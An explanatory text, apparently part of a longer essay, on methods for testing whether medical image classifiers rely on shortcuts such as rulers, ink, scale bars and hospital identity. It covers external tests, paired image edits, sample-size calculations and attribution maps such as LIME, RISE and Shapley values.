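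Daneshjou and colleagues had the weights for DeepDerm and HAM 10000, so they could train both networks further on part of DDI and test them on the rest. They couldn't do this with ModelDerm, whose weights they didn't have. The retraining closed the gap between skin tones, with DeepDerm reaching 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000 reaching 0.74 and 0.77. This makes it unlikely that the photographs of dark skin were too poor to classify. It doesn't establish what the networks relied on before retraining, and the retrained versions had the advantage of being tested on images from the same source as their new training data.

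The skin-tone labels are also open to question. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that the Fitzpatrick scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone and that researchers have questioned how repeatable it is.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Two earlier studies of chest X-rays examined more closely why accuracy fell. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

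A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Testing it on each training source separately was more revealing and required no images from a third hospital. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, both lower than on the two combined.

This can happen because an AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. At the prevalences above, roughly 73% of the pairs in the mixture consist of a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai and a healthy patient from the NIH. A network can rank all of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. They also trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount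 Sinai and NIH images.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They assembled five collections with the same overall rate of pneumonia, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and trained a network on each. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. Reversing the imbalance, so that the NIH had nearly all the pneumonia, had a similar but smaller effect.

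This is much better evidence than a single fall in accuracy, because unfamiliar scanners in Indiana would have affected all five networks. But the experiment requires training new networks, so an outsider can't run it on a withheld one. An outsider can still compare the AUC on the mixture with the AUC on each hospital's images, which requires only query access and suitable test images.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a data set from 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 NIH images, then trained networks on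 it as recent papers had done. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia.

The team tested several other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks lost as much, so the network's complexity did not explain it. The team also considered that images chosen for publication might show clearer signs of disease than ordinary hospital X-rays, whose labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when they counted Valencian X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They concluded that shortcuts were the best explanation, but they did not rule out that genuine signs of disease look different on other scanners. They also altered individual images, which provides more direct evidence.

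A network trained on the Valencian images also performed much worse on the others, so taking the positive and negative images from more similar sources, in the same region, had not solved the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn against trusting the accuracy that remains on an external test. Their networks relied on how the patient was positioned, which differed between positive and negative images in both data sets. A network could also easily detect the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both the training images and the new ones, a network can use it without losing accuracy. Zech and colleagues give a simpler example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that relied on tubes might do well at every hospital and still miss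 untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

An outsider can check in advance whether a test set contains a particular shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this for COVID-19 X-rays, using networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. A test set in which the suspected cue does not predict the diagnosis is a better choice for testing the network.

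### External tests of commercial skin classifiers

External tests of skin classifiers on the market still give mixed results. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled 18 studies of AI for skin diagnosis and found an overall AUC of about 0.88, but substantially lower performance in community clinics and on smartphone images.

Moleanalyzer pro, a German product that scores dermatoscope images from 0 to 1, shows how widely results for a single classifier can vary. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested it at two Australian clinics on 373 lesions, 114 of them melanomas. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, it caught 72 of the melanomas (63.2%) and correctly cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions (53.7%). The AUC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at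 the other. Earlier American and European studies of the same product reported sensitivities of 81.6% to 97.1% and specificities of 78.8% to 88.9%.

Moleanalyzer pro's poor results in the Australian test are not enough to conclude that it relies on something peculiar to European clinics, because the lesions were also hard to classify. The doctors, all with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy, tested it only on lesions they suspected were melanoma, which excluded the easy benign cases. The melanomas were also early. Of the 114, 85 had not grown beyond the outermost layer of skin, and none of the others was more than a millimetre deep. Miller and colleagues cite two other studies that found such classifiers do worse on thin melanomas. The result still counts against using it in a clinic that wants help with these lesions.

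In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) ran Moleanalyzer pro on two photographs of each of 350 lesions from the University of Heidelberg's archive, one taken through a dermatoscope and the other an ordinary close-up. Because both sets showed the same lesions, differences between lesions could not affect the comparison. The AUC fell from 0.866 on the dermatoscope images to 0.780 on the close-ups, and sensitivity fell from 88.2% to 60.5%, while specificity rose from 69.0% to 79.4%.

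Since the lesions were the same, neither the mix of diseases nor the difficulty of the diagnosis can explain the difference. The kind of picture was enough to lower accuracy, much as the new camera did in the worked example. Part of the lost sensitivity came from lower scores in general: moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.31 brought it back up to 69.7%. (The match isn't perfect. Vollmer and colleagues cropped the close-ups to remove distractions such as ink marks on the skin, so a network that relied on those marks might also have done worse on them.)

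In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) tested four consumer apps on 102 of the DDI images, half of them malignant. The apps did poorly, with an average sensitivity of 46.6% and an average specificity of 72.1%. ChatGPT had the highest sensitivity, at 58.8%, though the version they tested ran on GPT-4o, which newer models had already overtaken.

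The DDI images have been public for years, so a developer could have trained a later model on them. If the developer doesn't disclose the training images, an outsider can't confirm that a test set is external. Leaked test images would normally raise accuracy, so leakage is a greater worry when a classifier does well than when it does as badly as these apps did.

### Splitting the results by the cue

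An outsider can learn more about whether a network relies on a particular cue by reporting test results separately for malignant and benign lesions, with and without the cue. In the worked example, this is enough to tell the two networks apart on the original clinic's images. The ruler network has a sensitivity of 100% with a ruler and 0% without, and a specificity of 0% with a ruler and 100% without. The lesion network scores 80% in all four groups. The method works even if rulers are linked to malignancy in every available source of images, provided that some malignant lesions lack a ruler and some benign ones have one.

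As a partial test, Daneshjou and colleagues calculated whether each classifier was right more or less often when an image contained rulers or other markings. For ModelDerm and HAM 10000, the correlation was −0.01, practically zero. For DeepDerm it was −0.20, so it was wrong more often when there were markings.

A correlation of zero doesn't rule out that markings affect the classifier's answers, because it combines malignant and benign lesions. Suppose markings are equally common in both classes, and make a classifier answer "malignant" for an extra 30% of the malignant lesions and an extra 10% of the benign ones. DDI has nearly three times as many benign lesions as malignant ones, so the classifier would gain about as many right answers as it lost, and the correlation would be close to zero.

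DeepDerm's result is consistent with the network treating rulers as a sign of malignancy. About three quarters of the DDI lesions are benign, so a network that did this would make more mistakes on images with rulers. But skin tone could produce the same correlation. Markings were rarer in the images of dark skin, and DeepDerm was right more often on those images. Its published sensitivity and specificity imply that it was right about 57% of the time on dark skin and 45% on light skin. It ranked lesions on dark skin no better than chance, but was right more often because it called fewer of them malignant and most were benign. Reporting sensitivity and specificity with and without markings for each skin tone would help distinguish these explanations.

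### Matching and reweighting

Benign lesions with rulers tend to look more worrying than those without, and even a careful split doesn't correct for this. An outsider can reduce the problem by matching each benign lesion that has a ruler with a similar one that doesn't. The two should agree on diagnosis, body site and skin type, and ideally on how many dermatologists mistook them for cancer, which is a fair measure of how worrying a lesion looks. If the network still raises more false alarms for the lesions with rulers, it becomes more plausible that it relies on rulers. Matching can only account for differences that someone recorded. Adding a scale bar to an existing image avoids this limitation.

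If there are too few good partners, the outsider can reweight the results instead. For example, a network might be right about 90% of moles and 60% of rare tumours. Its accuracy would be 87% at a clinic where 90% of the lesions are moles, but 75% at a hospital where half are moles, even though it is equally accurate on each type of lesion at both places. Weighting the hospital's results to match the clinic's mix of lesions gives 87% again. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) applies this kind of adjustment to 2,500 cases from Stanford, where some photographs came from patients and others from clinicians. A shortcut isn't needed to explain any part of a drop in accuracy that disappears after reweighting.

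### How many images a test needs

External test sets often contain few positive cases, and sensitivity depends only on those. To estimate a sensitivity p to within ±d, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

malignant images. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 246. Shah and Agarwal calculated that 48 would be enough for the same margin, but they used a confidence level of 75%, and even then the formula gives 48 only if the sensitivity is near 90%. ChatGPT's sensitivity of 58.8% on 51 malignant images has a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 72%.

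A drop in performance is also easy to miss when the outside test set has few positive cases. In the study by Zech and colleagues, Indiana's 3,807 X-rays included only 39 cases of pneumonia. A network trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.725 on Indiana's, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval for the Indiana figure runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the true AUC there could have been well below the NIH figure, or even above it.

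Comparing two groups, such as malignant lesions with and without a ruler, takes more images. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between 80% and 50% takes about 36 malignant lesions per group, but detecting a difference between 80% and 70% takes about 290. If only one malignant lesion in ten has a ruler, finding 290 with rulers means collecting about 2,900 malignant lesions, and DDI has 171.

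Using pairs of pictures of the same lesion can reduce the number considerably. In the study by Vollmer and colleagues, Moleanalyzer pro was right about both pictures of 203 lesions and wrong about both pictures of 33, so these 236 lesions can't be used to tell which kind of picture is better. For the other 114 lesions, it was right about only the dermatoscope image in 76 cases and only the close-up in 38. If the kind of picture made no difference, the split should have been close to 57 and 57, and a split as uneven as 76 to 38 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. A clinic could test the effect of rulers in the same way by photographing each lesion once with a ruler and once without.

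## Changing one thing in an image and comparing the outputs

The outsider takes an image, makes a second version that differs only in one cue, submits both, and compares the outputs. Photographing a lesion once with a ruler and once without is one example. The average difference in score over many images is the measure of reliance from the first section.

The experiment requires only query access. It compares the network's outputs for two versions of each mole's image, so it no longer matters that doctors tend to measure the moles that look worrying.

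The dermatology department at the University of Heidelberg has run a series of such experiments on Moleanalyzer pro, the commercial classifier from the previous section. Its makers don't release the weights, but anyone with the product can submit an image and get a malignancy score.

### Testing whether the cue changed anything

If the classifier returns scores, the average difference over n pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual differences. Suppose adding a ruler to photos of 100 moles raises their scores by 0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The margin is about 0.03, so the true average probably lies between 0.03 and 0.09. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, but an increase that small may change few decisions.

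For decisions, the usual choice is McNemar's test. Let b be the number of images that the classifier calls malignant only with the cue, and c the number it calls malignant only without it. Pairs that get the same label twice drop out. If the cue pushed decisions in neither direction, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

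and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. When there are only a few changes, it is better to work out the coin tosses exactly. Five changes out of five in the same direction have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so even a clean sweep of five falls just short of the usual standard.

It is better to count labels than right answers. A general shift towards "malignant" corrects the labels of some melanomas but makes those of some benign lesions wrong, and these changes cancel in a count of right answers. In Vollmer and colleagues' comparison of dermatoscope images with close-ups, 114 lesions got the right label on only one of the two images. They split 76 to 38, which gives a χ² of 12.7. But the published error counts imply that 92 of these lesions got the label "malignant" only on the dermatoscope image and 22 only on the close-up, which gives a χ² of 43.

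### Ink and scale bars

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious lesion with a purple pen. In 2019 Julia Winkler's team at Heidelberg compared photographs of lesions before and after marking. The ink made Moleanalyzer pro more likely to classify a lesion as malignant (recounted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*). *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) describes the effect of such markings as a loss of specificity.

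The team's next experiment was much more relevant to the ruler claim. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) started with dermatoscope images of 130 lesions, 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They made six copies of each image and digitally superimposed a different scale bar on each copy, using bars from various manufacturers. They submitted all 910 images, including the originals, to Moleanalyzer pro.

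The table gives the published percentages and the number of lesions each one corresponds to.

| | Without a bar | With a bar |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 87.9% (94 of 107 moles) | 0% to 43.9% with four of the bars (0 to 47 moles) |
| Sensitivity | 87.0% (20 of 23 melanomas) | 87.0% to 95.7% (20 to 22 melanomas) |
| AUC | 0.953 | 0.520 to 0.848 with two of the bars |

With the worst bar, the classifier called every mole malignant. Even the mildest of the four bars cut the number of moles it called benign from 94 to 47. Chance can't explain a loss of that size. Even if all 13 moles that were false alarms without the bar were called benign with it, 60 others must have changed in the opposite direction, and a split of 60 to 13 gives a χ² of about 30.

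The abstract reports no significant change in sensitivity, but this doesn't show that the bars affected only moles, because the experiment couldn't have detected a significant rise. The classifier missed only three melanomas without a bar, so at most three could change from benign to malignant, and three coin tosses all land the same way 25% of the time. The bars may well have raised the melanomas' scores too, but most of those scores were already above the threshold, where a further rise changes no decision.

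The AUCs help separate two kinds of damage. Four bars lowered specificity, but only two significantly lowered the AUC. At least two bars must therefore have caused many false alarms while leaving the ranking of lesions largely intact, as would happen if a bar added a similar amount to every score. By contrast, with the bar that gave an AUC of 0.520, the score hardly distinguished moles from melanomas.

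Two of the six scale bars caused no significant loss of specificity, so "the network relies on scale bars" is too coarse a summary. An outsider who tested only one of those two would have concluded that scale bars were harmless. The bars may differ in length, thickness, colour, lettering or position, and the classifier could be responding to any of these. Finding out which would require more image pairs, for example pairs showing the same bar in black and in white.

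The experiment also doesn't show why the classifier responds. Some bars may have been more common beside melanomas in its training images, which would make them a shortcut in the strict sense. Alternatively, such bars may have been rare in those images, and an unfamiliar object raised the score for reasons unrelated to any diagnosis. Both would count as reliance, but only the first would support a story like Novoa's.

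Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping scale bars out of images meant for such a classifier unless its developers have taken measures against the effect.

### How much of the cue it takes

A dermatoscope is used to view the skin through a round tube, whose edge often leaves the corners of the picture black. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) took images without dark corners of 233 lesions (60 malignant and 173 benign) and added dark corners in three sizes.

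Small and medium corners made little difference to Moleanalyzer pro. Large ones raised its scores and lowered its specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, or 15 more false alarms. Sensitivity rose from 90.0% to 96.7%, or four more cancers caught, though this change was not statistically significant. The AUC barely changed, from 0.961 without corners to 0.962 with large ones. The classifier still ranked the lesions as well as before, but its fixed threshold of 0.5 was too low for the raised scores.

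Sies and colleagues would have found the classifier robust if they had used only small corners, and vulnerable if they had used only large ones. A cue that varies in degree needs to be tested at several levels.

In *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) applied this principle to networks they had trained themselves. Each type of edit had a single number controlling its strength. One network, which separated melanoma from other lesions, had an AUC of 0.92 on unedited images. Four increasing levels of blur lowered it to 0.91, 0.85, 0.74 and 0.62, while four levels of colour saturation left it at 0.91 or 0.92. A steady decline like the one for blur is more convincing than a single difference, because an accident of one edit is unlikely to produce it.

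A network's response to a cue need not be permanent. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports that networks learned to ignore dark corners, rather than treat them as melanoma, when the training images included such corners. This fits the idea that some of these responses come from unfamiliarity with the cue. It also means a manufacturer could remove the effect by retraining the network, without telling anybody.

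### How much the output changes when nothing does

Editing an image file leaves everything outside the edit unchanged, but a second photograph always differs slightly from the first, even if nobody has touched the lesion. Before attributing a difference in output between two photographs to a ruler, the outsider needs to know how much the output varies between two photographs of the same lesion without one.

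In 2026, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured how much Moleanalyzer pro's score changes between images of the same lesion, in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*. They took 2,744 dermatoscope images of 385 lesions with the same device, changing the magnification (30 or 40 times), rotating the image by quarter turns, or just repeating the photograph. The score changed by 0.102 on average, and in 7.5% of cases the change was enough to turn "benign" into "malignant" or the reverse. Agreement was highest when the team repeated the photograph without changing the magnification or rotation.

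Zimmermann and colleagues call this high robustness, and by the usual statistics it is, but it is still a lot of noise for an outsider testing a cue. In a set of 107 moles, a rate of 7.5% would mean about eight changed decisions with no change of cue. The mildest of the four harmful scale bars changed at least 47. The large dark corners are a closer case, because the 15 extra false alarms are only 8.7% of the benign lesions, but their direction distinguishes them from noise. Across repeat photographs, about as many decisions should change from benign to malignant as the other way round, and McNemar's test would find no significant difference.

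The same goes for scores. An average ruler effect of 0.06 would be smaller than the ordinary change in score between two pictures of one lesion. But ordinary changes raise some scores and lower others, so over 100 pairs they would average out to about 0.01 or 0.02.

Young and colleagues tested a network they had trained themselves. Its decision changed between photographs of the same lesion for 24 of the 79 lesions with more than one photograph (30%). This rate isn't comparable with the 7.5% for Moleanalyzer pro, because clinics usually photograph a lesion from several angles and distances, which makes the photographs less exact repeats, and because a lesion counted as inconsistent if any of its photographs disagreed with the others.

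Testing more versions of an image gives its score more chances to cross the decision threshold. Young and colleagues also rotated and flipped images and altered their brightness and contrast. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014, but 16 of 101 lesions in one test set got a different decision in at least one version. If each version had a 2% chance of changing the decision, independently of the rest, then ten versions would change it for 18% of lesions. An outsider who tries ten rulers on every mole and counts the moles whose decision ever changed will therefore get a high number even if the network hardly responds to rulers. Reporting the fraction of image pairs in which the decision changed avoids this problem.

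An outsider can measure the noise without access to a clinic. The ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* is a public set of 117 series, each with five successive images of the same lesion, from a study of how consistent two commercial networks were. Anyone can submit the series to another classifier. For a test with a physical ruler, the best arrangement is to photograph each lesion without the ruler, then with it, then without it again. The difference between the outputs for the first and third photographs measures the noise for the same lesions and camera in the same session.

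### When the edit changes more than the cue

The definition of reliance requires that nothing else change, and an edit can violate this in several ways.

A pasted ruler may look unnatural because it has hard edges, casts no shadow, and doesn't share the blur or lighting of the skin around it. The network may respond to these signs of pasting, which a real ruler wouldn't produce. Petrie and colleagues left hair and tattoos out of their study because both are difficult to simulate realistically. A scale bar is easier to imitate if the real ones are also digital overlays, since the imitation can then match the original almost pixel for pixel.

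The edit may also cover part of the lesion. Dermatologists use a mole's border in diagnosis, and a ruler lying across the border hides some of it. A change in the score might then be due to the hidden border.

Finally, the edit may bring in a second cue. Petrie and colleagues made images bluer by lowering their red values, which also makes them darker. The strongest version took 74 off red values that run from 0 to 255, and for a typical skin-coloured pixel this lowers the overall brightness by about 14%. The AUC for melanoma in one network fell from 0.92 to 0.81. Was that the colour or the darkness? Fortunately, the study also tested darkness separately, and a 20% cut in brightness lowered the AUC only to 0.91. So the colour must account for most of the drop. (DeGrave and colleagues also used colour shifts as a check in their audit of five skin classifiers.)

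The general way to control for the effect of editing itself is to make a neutral edit of the same size in the same place. Suppose a network classifies 12 of 100 benign moles as malignant in the original images, 45 with a pasted ruler, and 20 with a blank, skin-coloured strip where the ruler was. The ruler adds 33 false alarms, but the strip alone adds eight, through pasting or covering, so 25 are attributed to the ruler. A white strip would also subtract the effect of the ruler's brightness. The right control depends on the claim. If the claim is about rulers as objects, the skin-coloured strip is the right one, because a ruler's whiteness is part of the cue.

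The outsider can also test the cue by removing it, starting with photographs that already contain a ruler and filling in the skin behind it. Filling in leaves different traces from pasting, such as a smooth patch without pores or hairs. If adding a ruler raises the average malignancy score by 0.07 and removing one lowers it by about as much, editing traces are an unlikely explanation, because the traces of pasting would have to raise the score while those of filling in lowered it. As a control, the outsider can fill in an equally large patch of plain skin in photographs that never had a ruler.

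Removing rulers is also more relevant to the ruler claim than adding them. Removing them from real photographs measures how the network responds to the rulers that doctors actually used, beside the lesions they chose to measure, whereas adding them to a random set of moles measures how it would respond if doctors measured every mole.

An image generator can add a ruler with a plausible shadow, or remove one and fill the gap with realistic skin. But a generator that redraws the whole image may also alter the lesion. The outsider can guard against this by copying only the edited area back into the original file, which leaves every other pixel unchanged.

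An edit can also fail because too little of it reaches the network. Vollmer and colleagues note that Moleanalyzer pro shrinks every image to 299 by 299 pixels. If the original is 1,500 pixels wide, a tick mark two pixels thick becomes less than half a pixel thick and blends into the skin as a faint grey line. A null result with thin tick marks may be due more to the shrinking than to what the network learned. The outsider can check by shrinking the edited image to the same size and looking at it.

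### Other versions and other networks

A paired experiment tests one version of one network. Winkler and colleagues describe the Moleanalyzer pro they tested with scale bars as trained on more than 150,000 images. The one Vollmer and colleagues tested four years later was trained on 129,487. Unless the two teams counted differently, these are different networks with the same product name, and scale bars may affect the later one more, less, or not at all. Running the original 910 images through the current product would settle this in an afternoon.

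Winkler and colleagues also used only dermatoscope images of moles and melanomas, so extending their figures to other kinds of skin cancer or to phone photographs would be a guess.

The 2017 Stanford network is even further from what the experiment tested. Moleanalyzer pro uses a later Google design, Inception v4, and was trained on dermatoscope images, whereas the Stanford network was trained almost entirely on ordinary photographs. The Heidelberg bars were also digital overlays, while Novoa was talking about rulers on skin. The experiment shows that a skin cancer classifier good enough to sell can mistake a mole for a melanoma because of a measuring mark. This makes Novoa's account easier to believe, since it answers the objection that a well-trained network would never make such a mistake, but it isn't evidence that his network did. Because one classifier can respond strongly to four bars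 and hardly at all to two others, there is little basis for predicting how another would respond to a ruler.

The direction of the effect could also differ between image collections, because an object that a doctor placed next to the skin can point towards cancer in one and away from it in another. Petrie and colleagues trained networks on the public ISIC archive, where several thousand images of moles contain large coloured marking disks near the lesion. In early experiments, the networks used the disks as a cue. Since the disks lay beside moles, a network could learn to treat them as a sign that a lesion is benign.

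An outsider can't run the paired experiment on the Stanford network without query access to it. Some researchers have instead trained their own networks and tested them on images with rulers, but it's unclear how closely these copies resemble the original.

### Whether reliance does any harm

Branwen accepts that ink changes the output of Moleanalyzer pro but doubts that this is a fault. Doctors mark the lesions that worry them, so a classifier that takes ink into account may be more accurate in real clinics. He argues that the training images were realistic and already included such markings, and that the before-and-after comparison doesn't show any loss of accuracy in practice. He has the same doubt about the rulers in the Stanford images, because he expects dermatologists to keep measuring worrying lesions.

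The paired experiment is a good test of whether the network relies on ink, but a poor guide to its accuracy in a clinic. Ink might be useful there because doctors mark the lesions that concern them. The experiment deliberately breaks that link by putting ink on every lesion, including those no doctor would have marked. Someone who has shown that the network relies on ink therefore still has to argue that this makes it less accurate.

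Branwen's defence suits ink and hand-held rulers, which somebody chose to use, but not a scale bar that a device adds to every image or the dark corners left by a tube, because these carry no information about what the doctor thought. If a clinic's equipment printed the worst of the six bars on every picture, the network would classify every mole as malignant.

Even where bars appear more often beside suspicious lesions, the gain in melanomas detected may not justify the loss in moles classified correctly. Each of the four harmful bars reduced the number of moles classified correctly by at least 47 of 107, or 44%. The largest gain in sensitivity from any bar was two of 23 melanomas, or 9%. At those rates, a clinic would need about five melanomas with the bar for every mole with it to break even on the number of right answers. Few clinics measure that many melanomas per mole, though one could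 accept a lower ratio because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole.

A classifier that only detects ink also cannot give a useful second opinion to the doctor who made the marks. Suppose a doctor examines 100 lesions, ten of them melanomas, and marks 30 as suspicious, including nine of the melanomas. A classifier that labeled a lesion malignant whenever it detected ink would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 77%, which would look respectable in a table. But its output would only repeat the doctor's judgments, including the 21 false alarms, and it would miss the one melanoma the doctor overlooked, because that lesion has no ink on it.

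Branwen proposes a field trial that would use the classifier in various hospitals, follow every case until the diagnosis is certain, and check whether accuracy falls well below what it was on the original data. This would show whether the classifier works, but a fall in accuracy could have any of the causes in the previous section, not just ink. Photographing each lesion before and after the doctor marks it would isolate the ink's effect with little extra work. Comparing the classifier's outputs for the two photographs with the final diagnosis would show how much the ink changes the output and whether it moves it toward the correct diagnosis. To find out whether the classifier helps the doctor, the trial would also have to count the melanomas that the doctor left unmarked and the classifier caught.

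## Attribution maps and generated counterfactual images

A paired edit tests a cue that the outsider already suspects, whereas an attribution method can be used without a suspected cue. It takes one image and one output, and gives each part of the image a number for its share in that output. Software usually displays these numbers as a saliency map, with colours laid over the image. Many published statements about what a network "looks at" are based on such maps, including Esteva and colleagues' statement that their network ignores the background.

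### What each method needs from the network

Gradient methods need the weights. The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes, and a program computes it by working backwards through the layers. For the network f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an example from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the gradient is (w₁, w₂). An outsider without the weights could estimate a gradient by changing one value slightly at a time, but a 299 by 299 pixel colour image has 268,203 values, and each would need its own query.

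A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it can miss the effect of removing a ruler. Suppose a network adds 0.2 to the score when a ruler's contrast exceeds a threshold, and the ruler in the photograph is far above it. Changing the ruler's pixels slightly has no effect, so the gradient there is zero, but removing the ruler would lower the score by 0.2.

Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image b, often an all-black one, to the real image x. Pixel j receives

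(xⱼ − bⱼ) × the average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the path

With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, however much the classifier relies on it, because xⱼ − bⱼ is zero. This is a problem in dermatology, where the lesion is usually the darkest part of the image. DeGrave and colleagues therefore used Expected Gradients, a variant that uses many real images as baselines, in their audit of five skin classifiers.

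Grad-CAM, another popular method, also needs access to the network's internals. In a late layer, the network holds a coarse grid of values for each of many learned patterns. Grad-CAM multiplies each value by the gradient of the score with respect to that value, adds up the products at each grid position, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is blurry and can't show evidence against a category.

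An outsider with only query access has to cover parts of the image and see how the score changes. Occlusion, the simplest method, slides a blank square across the picture. LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP cover random combinations of regions instead. With the settings used for the comparisons in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), occlusion takes about 441 queries per image, LIME 1,000, and RISE 4,000 or 8,000 depending on the network. DeGrave and colleagues used 100,000 for KernelSHAP. If an app takes one second per picture, occlusion would take about seven minutes and KernelSHAP about 28 hours.

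### Four methods applied to one photograph

LIME comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper with the wolves and huskies. It replaces the network, in the neighbourhood of one image, with a formula simple enough to read:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. Describe each copy by a list z′ with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every grey one.
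3. Submit each copy z and record the score f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Find the formula g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … that minimises Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]², usually allowing only a few patches to have a weight other than zero.

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the attributions. LIME also works if the network returns only labels, with 1 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign" in place of the score.

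Take an invented photograph with a lesion and a ruler, and a network that gives these scores:

| | Ruler visible | Ruler grey |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion visible | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Lesion grey | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The ruler raises the score only when there is a lesion beside it. If a copy with one patch greyed gets a quarter of the unaltered image's weight, and a copy with both greyed gets a sixteenth, the best-fitting formula is g = −0.056 + 0.62 × lesion + 0.32 × ruler, so LIME assigns the ruler 0.32.

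RISE fits no formula. The importance of a pixel λ is the average score over all random masks that leave this pixel visible, or as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) puts it, "the mean prediction when a given pixel is included". Petsiuk and colleagues estimate it from N masks as

S(λ) ≈ 1 / (N × E[M]) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here I is the image, Mᵢ is a mask with values between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), E[M] is the average mask value, and ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, so hidden pixels turn black. Each mask starts as a 7-by-7 grid of random zeros and ones. The program enlarges the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels wide, which is too coarse to pick out a ruler's tick marks.

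If each patch in the example is visible half the time, RISE gives the ruler a value of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 and the lesion (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70. A patch of skin that makes no difference would get 0.45, the average of all four scores. The neutral value on a RISE map is therefore this average, not zero, and the ruler's importance is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. The ruler's Shapley value is the average change in score when the ruler is uncovered, taken over every possible order of uncovering the patches one at a time. If the ruler comes first, the score stays at 0.2. If it comes second, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The average of these changes, 0 and 0.4, is 0.2.

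| Method | Lesion | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| RISE, above neutral | 0.25 | 0.10 |

All of these numbers are correctly computed from the same four outputs. They differ because the methods average the ruler's effect over different sets of altered photographs, some of which lack the lesion. Reliance, as defined at the start, is the difference in output between the real photograph with and without the ruler, which is the 0.40 in the top row. If somebody has already named the cue, the simplest of these methods is therefore the best, provided the outsider covers exactly the cue with grey. This amounts to a paired edit.

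Painting part of an image grey can itself affect a classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval region on a plain background may lead a classifier to output "balloon". Similarly, a skin classifier might mistake a black square on pale skin for a very dark lesion.

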